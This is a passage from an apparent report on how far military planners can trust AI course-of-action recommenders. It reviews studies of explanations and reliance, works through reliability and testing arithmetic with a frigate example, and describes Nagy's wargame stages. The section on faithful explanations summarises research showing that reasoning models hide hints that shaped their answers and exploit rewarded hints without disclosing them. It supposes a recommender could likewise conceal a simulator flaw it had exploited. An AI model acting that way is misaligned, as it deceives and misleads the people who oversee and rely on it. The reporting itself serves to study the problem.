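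Confidence scores can help people judge when to trust an AI without making their decisions more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. People alone were right 65 percent of the time and the AI 75 percent. Those who saw confidence scores switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, so their trust was better calibrated. Their final answers were no more accurate, though, because the cases that were uncertain for the AI were also hard for people. Knowing that advice is doubtful helps little when a person has no better answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested bar charts that showed how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The charts improved neither calibration nor accuracy,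 but only nine people saw them, so this result is weak evidence.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured each difference as g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

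Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. If so, explanations from an AI that recommends courses of action will be most useful to planners who could have written a decent plan without it.

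### When checking is cheap

By 2022, studies had usually found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this was because checking the explanations in most experiments took about as much work as doing the task. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and many will accept the answer if checking saves them no effort.

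In five studies with 731 people, participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested exits, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no difference in small and medium ones. The same route written out as a list of turns did no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Nobody accepted a wrong exit in the most obvious version, where the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, but only 15 people saw that version.

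A plan for the frigate has limits that an officer can check, much like the walls of a maze. If the recommender prints each fighter's fuel need next to its fuel capacity, an officer can find an impossible patrol in seconds, whereas working out the rotation from scratch might take an hour. But the maze studies tested explanations under favorable conditions, since every wrong suggestion contained a visible flaw. A military plan may respect every limit and still fail because the missile boats come from an unexpected direction.

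### What language models add

Language models give explanations with almost every answer, right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times. The person ended up agreeing with it in 9 of these cases, and confidence in those 9 averaged 6.15 out of 7. In a larger controlled experiment, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did contradictions that people could see within an explanation.

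Different kinds of explanation may have different effects. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each condition. The last column below applies the a/b test to their results:

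| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Giving arguments for and against produced the best ratio of right to wrong answers accepted. This result is promising but needs a bigger trial, because with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in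 each condition, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 54 and 47 percent about a third of the time.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found clearer benefits, though only on one kind of task. They gave people LSAT questions and answers from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that 60 percent were right, with 20 people per condition. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5 percent, and people who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5 percent, better than the model alone. With explanations, people followed more of the model's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, but they still failed to correct over half of its errors.

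Cohen and colleagues also tested explanations that Bansal and colleagues had prepared from an LSAT textbook, and these produced a score of only 55.5 percent. Each explanation was at most two sentences long, so a fuller argument may have given readers more to check against the question.

Explanations did not help in the same way with visual puzzles, where people had to infer the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 percent to 50 percent when they saw the AI's answer and was 49 percent after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. People can check an argument about a written passage against the text more easily than they can check a description of shapes against a picture. A military plan involves both kinds of checking,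 since it has written timings and orders as well as movements across a map.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's justifications help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a reader cannot do well just by agreeing with a model that is usually right. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to identify from the justifications.

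Training can make justifications less useful for catching errors. Zhu and colleagues had three language models rate one small model's answers to school mathematics questions. Of the wrong answers that the raters missed when they saw the answer alone, they caught 72 percent when they also saw the justification. After a training stage that favours responses people prefer, the figure was 60 percent. Some of this decline may arise because stronger models make their mistakes on harder questions, although the score partly allows for difficulty. In a separate check with 19 students, justifications lowered accuracy from 84 to 81 percent. The risk is that an improved recommender makes fewer mistakes but the remaining ones are harder to detect.

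The newest pooled analysis is more favourable to explanations than the 2024 one, but it doesn't settle whether they help. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Studies in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people alone. That comparison has the flaw Bansal and colleagues identified, because an explanation that made people defer to a stronger AI would produce the same gain. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and say it does not establish that explanations caused the larger gains.

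### Planning and military tasks

Explanations have had better results in experiments on tasks closer to recommending a course of action. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes work on explanations for military commanders, funded through Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. People allocated resources with help from an AI planning program. They performed better and trusted the program more when it explained its decisions than when it didn't. The university's summary gives no sample size. It also doesn't separate good advice from bad, so the gain could mean that people caught more errors, or only that they followed a good planner more often.

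Studies of uninhabited vehicles come closer to an answer. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, which drew on advice from Australian Defence, a program called the Recommender names the best vehicle for a mission as Plan A and an alternative as Plan B. The participant can accept Plan A or choose Plan B. Researchers in this field vary the program's transparency, meaning how much of its working the screen shows. A basic display shows the program's goals. A fuller one adds its reasons, such as how it weighed each vehicle's capabilities, and the fullest also shows the projected outcome of following the advice.

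*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of such work, describes studies in which more transparency led people to accept more correct proposals (raising a in the test) and reject more incorrect ones (lowering b). The effect is moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports 0.43 standard deviations in its team's earlier experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that confidence scores did not help people use the vehicle program's advice more accurately, a worse result than in the income study by Zhang and colleagues.

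The vehicle display probably works because it makes checking easy. It puts two options side by side and shows how the program scored them, so a person can spot a wrong weighting without redoing the whole calculation. Highlighted phrases in a beer review save much less effort, because the reader still has to read the review. A full course of action is harder to display than a choice between two vehicles. If the recommender ranks plan Alert first because its simulation assumes too much radar warning, the scores on the screen will contain that error, and neither they nor the weightings will show that the assumption is wrong.

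None of these experiments put lives at stake. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 undergraduates chose vehicles for 150 simulated missions and could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found only one study whose task was itself risky, taking apart traction batteries for recycling. The larger bonuses in the maze studies made people check more carefully, and danger might have the same effect on a commander. But a commander may also have less time, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory implies that people check less when checking is harder.

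### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the faithfulness of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

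The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The models learned to do this almost every time, yet in most of the tasks they mentioned the hint in less than 2 percent of cases. A recommender that had learned to exploit a flaw in its simulator could similarly justify its plan as sound tactics without mentioning the flaw.

These models are now old, but later work still gives reason for concern. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which leading models had information about themselves that outsiders lacked, but this did not produce justifications that people could verify. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose connection between the correctness of a model's written reasoning and the correctness of its answer. They add that the main AI companies appear to show users a summary of the reasoning instead of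 the reasoning itself, so the real cause of an answer could also be lost in the summary.

Readers are poor judges of faithfulness. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after the answer existed, but for only 56.5 percent of the reasoning R1 had produced while working out the answer.

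How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what the staff wants to know. It can still contain true statements that officers can check, such as that plan Alert needs 35 minutes' warning. But it may leave out the factor that decided the ranking, which would make it a poor guide to what the software will recommend next. For predicting recommendations and investigating failures, a log of which databases an agent consulted and what they returned is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

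Persuasiveness is also a separate quality from soundness. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Changing someone's opinion or getting them to donate doesn't show that the argument was sound. If a model can make an equally convincing case for a good plan and a bad one, the a/b ratio is exactly one. An officer who asks such a model to defend its recommendation can't use how convincing the defense is to judge whether the plan is good.

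### Explanations that help catch bad plans

The evidence favours explanations that give the staff something to check, and the simplest thing to check is whether a plan stays within its limits. For plan Alert, the recommender could list the fuel, crew hours and aircraft that the plan uses next to what is available, and the warning that the plan needs next to what the radar aircraft can provide. Highlighting any figure over its limit would serve the same purpose as the blue line in the maze. Ordinary software should calculate these figures from the plan, because a language model might state them wrongly.

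Assumptions are useful if the staff can trace them. Kim and colleagues asked people how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer at first, noticing the mistake only after checking sources. The frigate's staff needs to be able to check the system's assumptions in the same way. "Six fighters serviceable" looks like a fact, but adding "according to last week's maintenance table" lets an officer know whom to call. Checking sources doesn't always prevent errors, however. Participants still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer in four of the 30 cases where they checked sources.

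Comparing a recommended plan with rejected ones can show what the recommendation gives up. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) describes software that answers questions such as why a plan uses one action and not another. The software adds the user's alternative to the problem as a requirement, makes a new plan that satisfies it, and compares this with the original. The frigate's commander could ask why the fighters should not fly overhead at night and wait on the runway by day, and get a complete plan for doing so, with its own simulated chance of success. Failure to find such a plan doesn't prove that none exists, so Sarwar also proposes a method for proving, within set bounds, that there is none.

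The experimental support for comparison is mixed. Arguments for and against gave the best ratio in the study by Palod and colleagues, and the vehicle experiments put two plans side by side. But Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's second choice as well as its first did not significantly improve accuracy. When the AI was unsure, the second explanation made people less inclined to agree with it, but they still had to find the right answer themselves. The plans being compared can also share a mistake. If both of the frigate's plans rely on the same faulty radar model, the difference between their scores may look precise but mean little. The red cell, or a program that doesn't use the same simulation, is better placed to argue against the first choice. Zhu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Justifications became easier to judge when they included information from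 other attempts or outside fact-checks, but not when the model only reworded them or expressed its confidence differently.

Information about an AI system's uncertainty can alert users to problems that other kinds of explanation miss. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) imagine an analyst using software that identifies enemy vehicles. The explanation shows that the software relied on a camouflage pattern, and the analyst doubts the result because several types of vehicle have that pattern. Later, the enemy introduces a new pattern. An explanation could now be meaningless, because the software's training data included nothing similar, so the analyst needs a warning that the case is unfamiliar to the software.

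Tomsett and colleagues distinguish this lack of knowledge from chance. A figure of 81 percent for plan Alert might mean the software has simulated many similar nights and the ship sank in about a fifth of them. It might also be an extrapolation from calm weather to a storm the software has never simulated. The recommender should show which it is, since the commander may accept a known one-in-five risk but should trust an extrapolated 81 percent less. As the income experiment showed, even a good warning improves the decision only if the staff has another plan or knowledge of its own to fall back on.

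## How reliable the system must be and how many trials can show it

Nagy argues that a commander needs to trust the software more when the objective is greater, especially when lives are at stake. He also says commanders must weigh the risk of using it against the reward, so a side that badly needs to decide faster than its opponent may accept more risk. He wants an "extremely high percentage" of successful plans before anyone commits forces on a surprising forecast, but he doesn't say what percentage, or how many trials would establish it. Simple arithmetic gives a rough answer to both questions.

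### The required reliability

A commander who receives a recommendation can follow it or take the best alternative, which is usually the staff's own plan. Let B be the gain over that alternative if the advice is good, L the loss if it is bad, and p the chance that it is good. On average, following the advice gains pB and loses (1 − p)L. The gain is larger when

p > L/(L + B)

The right-hand side is the required reliability. It is 0.90 if the harm from bad advice is nine times the benefit from good advice, and 0.99 if the harm is ninety-nine times the benefit.

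In the 200 imagined wargames of the frigate's situation, plan Alert saved the ship in 94 percent of the games with a radar aircraft and 38 percent of those without one. Suppose that the recommender's first choice was always Alert, and that the staff would otherwise choose plan Overhead, which saves the ship 74 percent of the time with or without the aircraft. Advice to use Alert then gains 20 percentage points when the aircraft is available and loses 36 when it isn't. The required reliability is 36/56, or about 64 percent, so the commander should choose Alert only if the chance of having the aircraft is higher than that.

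The required reliability is highest when the software has little to add, so a staff that already has a good plan should be hard to persuade. If Alert raised the ship's chances from 74 to 78 percent on a good night, and still lowered them to 38 percent on a bad one, the required reliability would be 36/40, or 0.90. If it raised them by only a third of a percentage point on a good night, the required reliability would be about 0.99.

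Checking the advice can make up for some unreliability, but not much. In terms of odds, the advice is worth following when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/B. Software that is right 95 percent of the time gives odds of 19 to 1. A staff that checks each plan multiplies those odds by a/b, the share of good plans it accepts divided by the share of bad plans it accepts. Raising the odds to 99 to 1 would take a ratio above 5. With the best explanations in the exam-question experiment by Palod and colleagues, the ratio was 1.44, which would raise the odds only to about 27 to 1.

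### Whether higher stakes need higher reliability

If B and L both grow tenfold, the required reliability stays the same. The commander needs a 64 percent chance of having the radar aircraft whether the frigate has 20 people aboard or 200. Nagy's principle, as a claim about reliability, therefore holds only when the possible losses grow faster than the possible gains.

They often do, because some losses are permanent. A navy that loses a cargo can send another, but if it loses its only frigate in the region, it also loses everything the ship would have done for the rest of the campaign. L has to include that lost future work. If software is right 95 percent of the time, and a campaign has 20 decisions in which one bad plan would mean defeat, the chance of getting through all 20 is 36 percent. The gains from earlier good plans can't make up for losing the campaign.

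The staff should discard unlawful plans before applying the rule. Otherwise, even if it added civilian deaths to L, a large enough B could make an unlawful attack look worthwhile.

Nagy's principle is easier to defend if it concerns the amount of evidence. Suppose the staff overestimates the software and picks a plan that lowers the ship's chance of survival by ten percentage points. If everyone aboard dies when the ship sinks, an average of 2 more people die with 20 aboard, and 20 more with 200 aboard. The hundred extra wargames that might have exposed the mistake require the same resources in both cases. Higher stakes therefore justify more testing even when the required reliability doesn't change.

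Delay can sharply lower the required reliability. If the staff has no time to make a plan, and the ship has only a 40 percent chance without one, Alert gains 54 points with the radar aircraft and loses 2 without it. The requirement then falls from 64 percent to about 4 percent.

A weak human alternative has the same effect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery. A moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, both because human surgeons make enough mistakes and because the robot could operate where they cannot. Littlewood and Strigini also note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Protecting against the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, while protecting against the system's own faults calls for simple, conservative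 designs.

But someone has to measure how good the human alternative is. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, discusses this problem for self-driving cars. Human drivers are an uncertain benchmark because many crashes go unreported and driving keeps getting safer. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A planning staff's success rate is even harder to measure because no two operations are alike. The rate may also fall if officers get out of practice by leaving the planning to software. That would lower the reliability the software needs without making the software any better.

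### How many successes are enough

In a trial, the recommender gives advice on a new case and evaluators judge whether the advice was good. If the true chance of good advice is only R, the chance of n good results in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the software is better than R, testers want this to be no more than 5 percent, so that software which falls short would rarely pass by luck. For any confidence level C, the formula used by Kalra and Paddock gives the number of trials:

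n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

The table shows the results at 95 percent confidence. The last column allows one failure.

| Required reliability | Loss from bad advice compared with gain from good | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 times | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 99 times | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 999 times | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The third column is approximately three divided by the acceptable failure rate, so each extra nine in the required reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of trials by ten.

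These tests also reject a lot of good software. A recommender that is right 99.5 percent of the time fails half as often as a 99 percent requirement allows, yet it has a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers who want to pass such software more often have to allow some failures and run more trials.

A record with failures gives a range of plausible values for the recommender's true reliability. If it succeeds in 97 of 100 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 91.5 to 99.4 percent. This is enough to show that its reliability exceeds 90 percent, but not whether it exceeds 99 percent. Describing the software only as "97 percent reliable" would leave out this uncertainty.

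A commander who has to decide tonight can act on less evidence, because the expected outcome of a single decision depends on the best estimate of p, not the lowest plausible value. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for someone who starts with no idea of the success rate and then sees n successes in n trials. The estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 0.90 after 8 successes and 0.99 after 98. An armed force that will use the software hundreds of times has more reason to insist on 29 or 299 successes, because if it overestimates the software, it will repeat the mistake.

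Even a perfect record is weaker evidence of long-term reliability than people may expect. By a similar calculation, Littlewood and Strigini show that software that has run for a certain time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing, if nobody knows anything else about it. After 299 flawless trials, the chance that the next 299 will also be flawless is about one in two.

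Showing that the recommender is better than the staff takes more trials than showing that it meets a fixed standard. Suppose its plans save the ship in 80 percent of wargames and the staff's plans in 74 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 600 games with the recommender's plans and 600 with the staff's. Testing both sets of plans on the same scenarios would reduce the number, since the difficulty of the scenarios would then affect both sets equally.

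### The limits of proof by testing

The best-known work on this problem, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a requirement typical of aircraft controls, at most one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years to see the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

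Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 percent confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to do this. Showing that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

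Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers need another long run without failures to be sure that it hasn't.

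A course-of-action recommender is an easier case in two ways. It can be far less reliable than an aircraft, because L is rarely millions of times larger than B. It also gives advice perhaps once a day, whereas flight software responds many times a second. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can establish even very high reliability for a system that people use rarely and can test quickly. If a system handles one case a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years.

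But they warn that someone must also judge whether each answer was correct, which is the slow part with a military plan. If a team of officers can play and judge one wargame per working day, 29 trials take six weeks, 299 take more than a year and 2,995 take about twelve years. Simulated battles are much faster, but the result depends on the simulation. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looked back at the debate after twenty years and described the same shift. Cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about whether the test set-up and the scoring program were correct.

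They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Ashmore (2014), who worked at the British defence laboratory Dstl, similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For a recommender, human-judged trials can easily test a requirement of 0.90. Testing 0.99 is expensive, and testing 0.999 is impractical unless officers are willing to trust a simulation.

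### Starting from what is already known

The count of 299 trials is calculated without using anything known about the software beforehand. Bayesian methods include such knowledge by starting with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is, and updating it as results come in. But an assessor who has to assign a probability to every possible rate may make the prior too optimistic without noticing.

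Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior that fits them. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 paper on self-driving cars, the main belief is a confidence θ that the developers have met a target failure rate ε, which is stricter than the limit b that the assessor wants to demonstrate. After n trials without failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the true failure rate is within b:

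θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that software that misses its target has a failure rate just over the limit, where testing is least likely to reveal the problem.

To show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers, an assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer would need 69 million miles of driving without a death. An assessor who was only 10 percent confident of this would need 476 million. The standard figure is 275 million.

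The same formula applies to a recommender. If the required reliability is 0.99 and the design target is 0.999, an assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the developers met the target needs 83 trials without failure, and one who starts out 10 percent confident needs 569. If the first assessor also believes that no recommender can do better than one bad plan in 10,000, a single failure raises the total from 83 trials to 539.

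So prior knowledge reduces the number of trials needed only for assessors who can justify their confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests basing θ on the fraction of similar systems, with similar checks, that turned out to be as good as their makers thought. No such history is public for course-of-action recommenders. Littlewood and Strigini found that people often made strong claims for software development methods on little evidence. An assessor who has only the supplier's word should expect to need closer to 569 trials than 83.

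### When the count is misleading

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that for software of a given reliability, one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Wargames easily break this assumption. If a staff plays 30 variations on each of 10 scenarios, a flaw that ruins one game will probably ruin others based on the same scenario. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between games that share a scenario, the 300 games provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, which is enough to test a reliability requirement of 0.90 but not one of 0.99.

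*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who suspects that test results are not independent and that successes and failures come in clusters. As successes accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises and then falls. A very long run without failure might mean that the software is excellent, but it might also mean that the test cases are too easy or that the scorers are missing failures. A few scattered failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they are evidence against clustering. If a recommender wins 299 wargames in a row, the staff should check how hard the red cell tried to beat it.

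The test cases must also resemble the real mission and occur in the same proportions. The scenario writers chose to make the radar aircraft available in 150 of the 200 imagined games. If it is available only half the time at sea, plan Alert will save the ship 66 percent of the time, not 80, and plan Overhead is better. Running more games with the same mix of scenarios would make the 80 percent estimate more precise, but it would still be based on the aircraft being available 75 percent of the time.

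A test record is weaker evidence when the conditions or the software change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives the example of cars that have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, just enough to show that they are as safe as human drivers there. An assessor who is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the cars needs no further testing. An assessor who is 99 percent sure needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80 percent sure needs about 170 million, more than if they had started afresh. That last figure results from the method's pessimism, and a sensible assessor would discard the old record and start again. The same calculation applies to a software update. A staff whose supplier replaces the underlying language model every few months may never complete 299 trials on any one version.

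Luck tends to make the winner of a contest between recommenders look better than it is, as it does the top plan in a search. Suppose ten companies each submit a recommender that is right exactly 90 percent of the time, and a buyer puts each through 29 trials. Each recommender has less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the ten gets one is 38 percent. The buyer can guard against this by running fresh trials on the winner or by requiring 51 successes in a row from each entrant. The same problem arises when a single company tests one version after another and reports only the best result.

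Averages can also hide rare disasters. The rule uses one value of L, but bad plans do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a recommender is right 99 percent of the time and its bad plans usually do nine times as much harm as a good plan does good, so it easily exceeds the required 0.90. If one plan in a thousand causes a disaster that does 2,000 times as much harm as a good plan does good, these disasters alone do, on average, about twice as much harm as all the good plans do good. About three in four series of 299 random trials wouldn't include any of these disastrous plans, so testers have to search for them deliberately.

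Test records therefore need to show what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor for self-driving cars that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. They compared assessors who know which kind of failure occurred with assessors who know only that something failed. Without failures, both need the same amount of testing. After one failure, an assessor who ignores the difference may conclude that a modest amount of further testing will restore confidence. In one example, an assessor who considers the difference needs about a thousand times more. In another, no amount is enough, because the assessor can't rule out that good software never fails in that way, which makes a single such failure strong evidence that the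 software is bad. The paper's failure rates are far below anything a recommender needs, so the size of the gap won't carry over, but a staff should still record needless deployments separately from missed attacks.

They also explain why it is hard to score advice that someone has followed. If a car brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show that it needed to brake. Evaluators have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on the model they use. Similarly, a frigate that survives under plan Alert might also have survived under plan Overhead. Even on nights when Alert is the better choice, the ship still sinks 6 times in 100. Counting ships saved and lost therefore doesn't show whether the advice was good, and evaluators need an estimate of how the alternative would have done in each trial.

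### The frigate on a stormy night

The 200 games didn't cover storms, but the allied squadron that flies the radar aircraft may have its own records. Suppose the aircraft managed to fly on 18 of the last 30 stormy nights. That is 60 percent, below the required 64, so the commander should choose plan Overhead.

With only thirty nights, the confidence interval runs from 41 to 77 percent, which includes values on both sides of the requirement. If the true figure is 60 percent, choosing Alert by mistake would lower the ship's chances by only 2.4 points, because the two plans are almost equally good when p is close to the required reliability. At 41 percent, Alert would be about 13 points worse than Overhead, and at 77 percent it would be about 7 points better. The commander could narrow that range by calling the squadron to ask whether the aircraft can fly tonight.

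## Building a track record in wargames, experiments and live tests

The allied squadron knows how its radar aircraft perform in storms because it has flown them on stormy nights. A new recommender has no such track record, so someone has to build one before a commander needs it. Nagy would do this in wargames, where the software can learn how an enemy responds to each move, and in tests of real equipment, where it can learn how its own side's aircraft and weapons perform.

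### Nagy's nine stages

A wargame has a blue team for one's own side, a red team for the enemy and a white team of umpires. Nagy wants the software to work for all three before it advises anyone in the field. The first seven of his nine stages take place in wargames, the eighth in equipment tests and the ninth in operations.

| Stage | What the software does | Example from the frigate case |
|---|---|---|
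| 1 | Moves and tracks the pieces, and automates some of the umpiring | Fighters burn fuel at their real rate |
| 2 | Records the starting position and the result the commander wants | Ship motionless at hour 0, afloat at hour 30 |
| 3 | Finds the best plan if there were no enemy | The cheapest way to keep aircraft near the ship |
| 4 | Finds the best plan against an enemy who resists | Plan Alert |
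| 5 | Repeats stages 2 to 4 for the enemy, who also has imperfect intelligence | The best way to sink the ship |
| 6 | Umpires with full knowledge of both sides, then replays the game with variations | The same raid with less radar warning |
| 7 | Compares what each side believed with the truth, and counts what opponents attacked | Nobody attacked the tug |
| 8 | Writes scripts for equipment tests and corrects its data from the results | Time how long six fighters take to get airborne |
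| 9 | Advises commanders in the field | Rank the three plans tonight |

Stage 7 is Nagy's method for finding surprises. The software looks for things that opponents rarely attack, even though attacking them would do great damage. If no red team attacks the tug, and losing it would leave the frigate stranded for days longer, the staff has found a danger that its own players overlooked.

In stage 8, engineers test the equipment in normal conditions, then under an attack that it can counter, and then under an attack that gets through, to see whether the mission can continue. Wargames run at the same time, and each team uses the other's results to correct its own work. If the fighters need 14 minutes to get airborne rather than the 10 that the wargamers assumed, plan Alert needs 39 minutes' warning instead of 35. The software enters stage 9 only when the wargamers and the test engineers both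 agree.

### Event-verb-event chains

Wargamers talk about tactics and engineers about measurements, so Nagy puts both into one format, the event-verb-event chain. An event is the state of the world at one moment, written as a list of conditions. A verb is an action that takes time and changes some of those conditions, which produces the next event. In the simplest version, a condition is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Plan Alert might begin like this:

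1. Event: radar aircraft on station = 1, radio link = 1, fighters fuelled = 1
2. Verb: report the raid
3. Event: airfield warned = 1
4. Verb: take off and fly to the ship
5. Event: fighters at the ship = 1

The enemy tries to change a condition from 1 to 0. If it jams the radio link, nobody can report the raid and the rest of the chain fails. Nagy wants the software to prepare both a counter that keeps the condition at 1, such as a second aircraft that relays the report on another frequency, and a backup chain in case the counter fails. For example, the airfield could treat ten minutes of silence from the radar aircraft as an alarm and send two fighters to patrol above the ship.

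The recommender therefore offers two types of plan. One does best across the variations it has simulated, and the other still succeeds when an important condition drops to 0.

Nagy expects chains to include thousands of conditions. Software can easily switch off each one in turn, but combinations are harder, since a plan with 1,000 conditions has 499,500 possible pairs. Combinations matter because an enemy who jams the radio will probably do something else at the same time. The method also covers only conditions that somebody has listed. Japan's plan for Midway depended on the Americans not being able to read Japanese messages. A chain that didn't list that condition could not have included a backup in case it failed.

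Nagy's paper reports no trial of the nine stages. It cites a prototype as evidence that the approach can run on modest computers, not that it gives good advice.

The design also has two weaknesses as a way of building a record. First, the software umpires the games used to score it. If it overrates the radar aircraft, that mistake will affect its plan, the enemy's reply and the verdict on who won. For games that count towards the record, the umpires should be people, or software that someone else built. Second, the recommender keeps learning from live data in stage 9, so commanders soon use a different version from the one the wargamers and engineers approved, and the approved version's record only partly applies to it.

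### The DASH experiments

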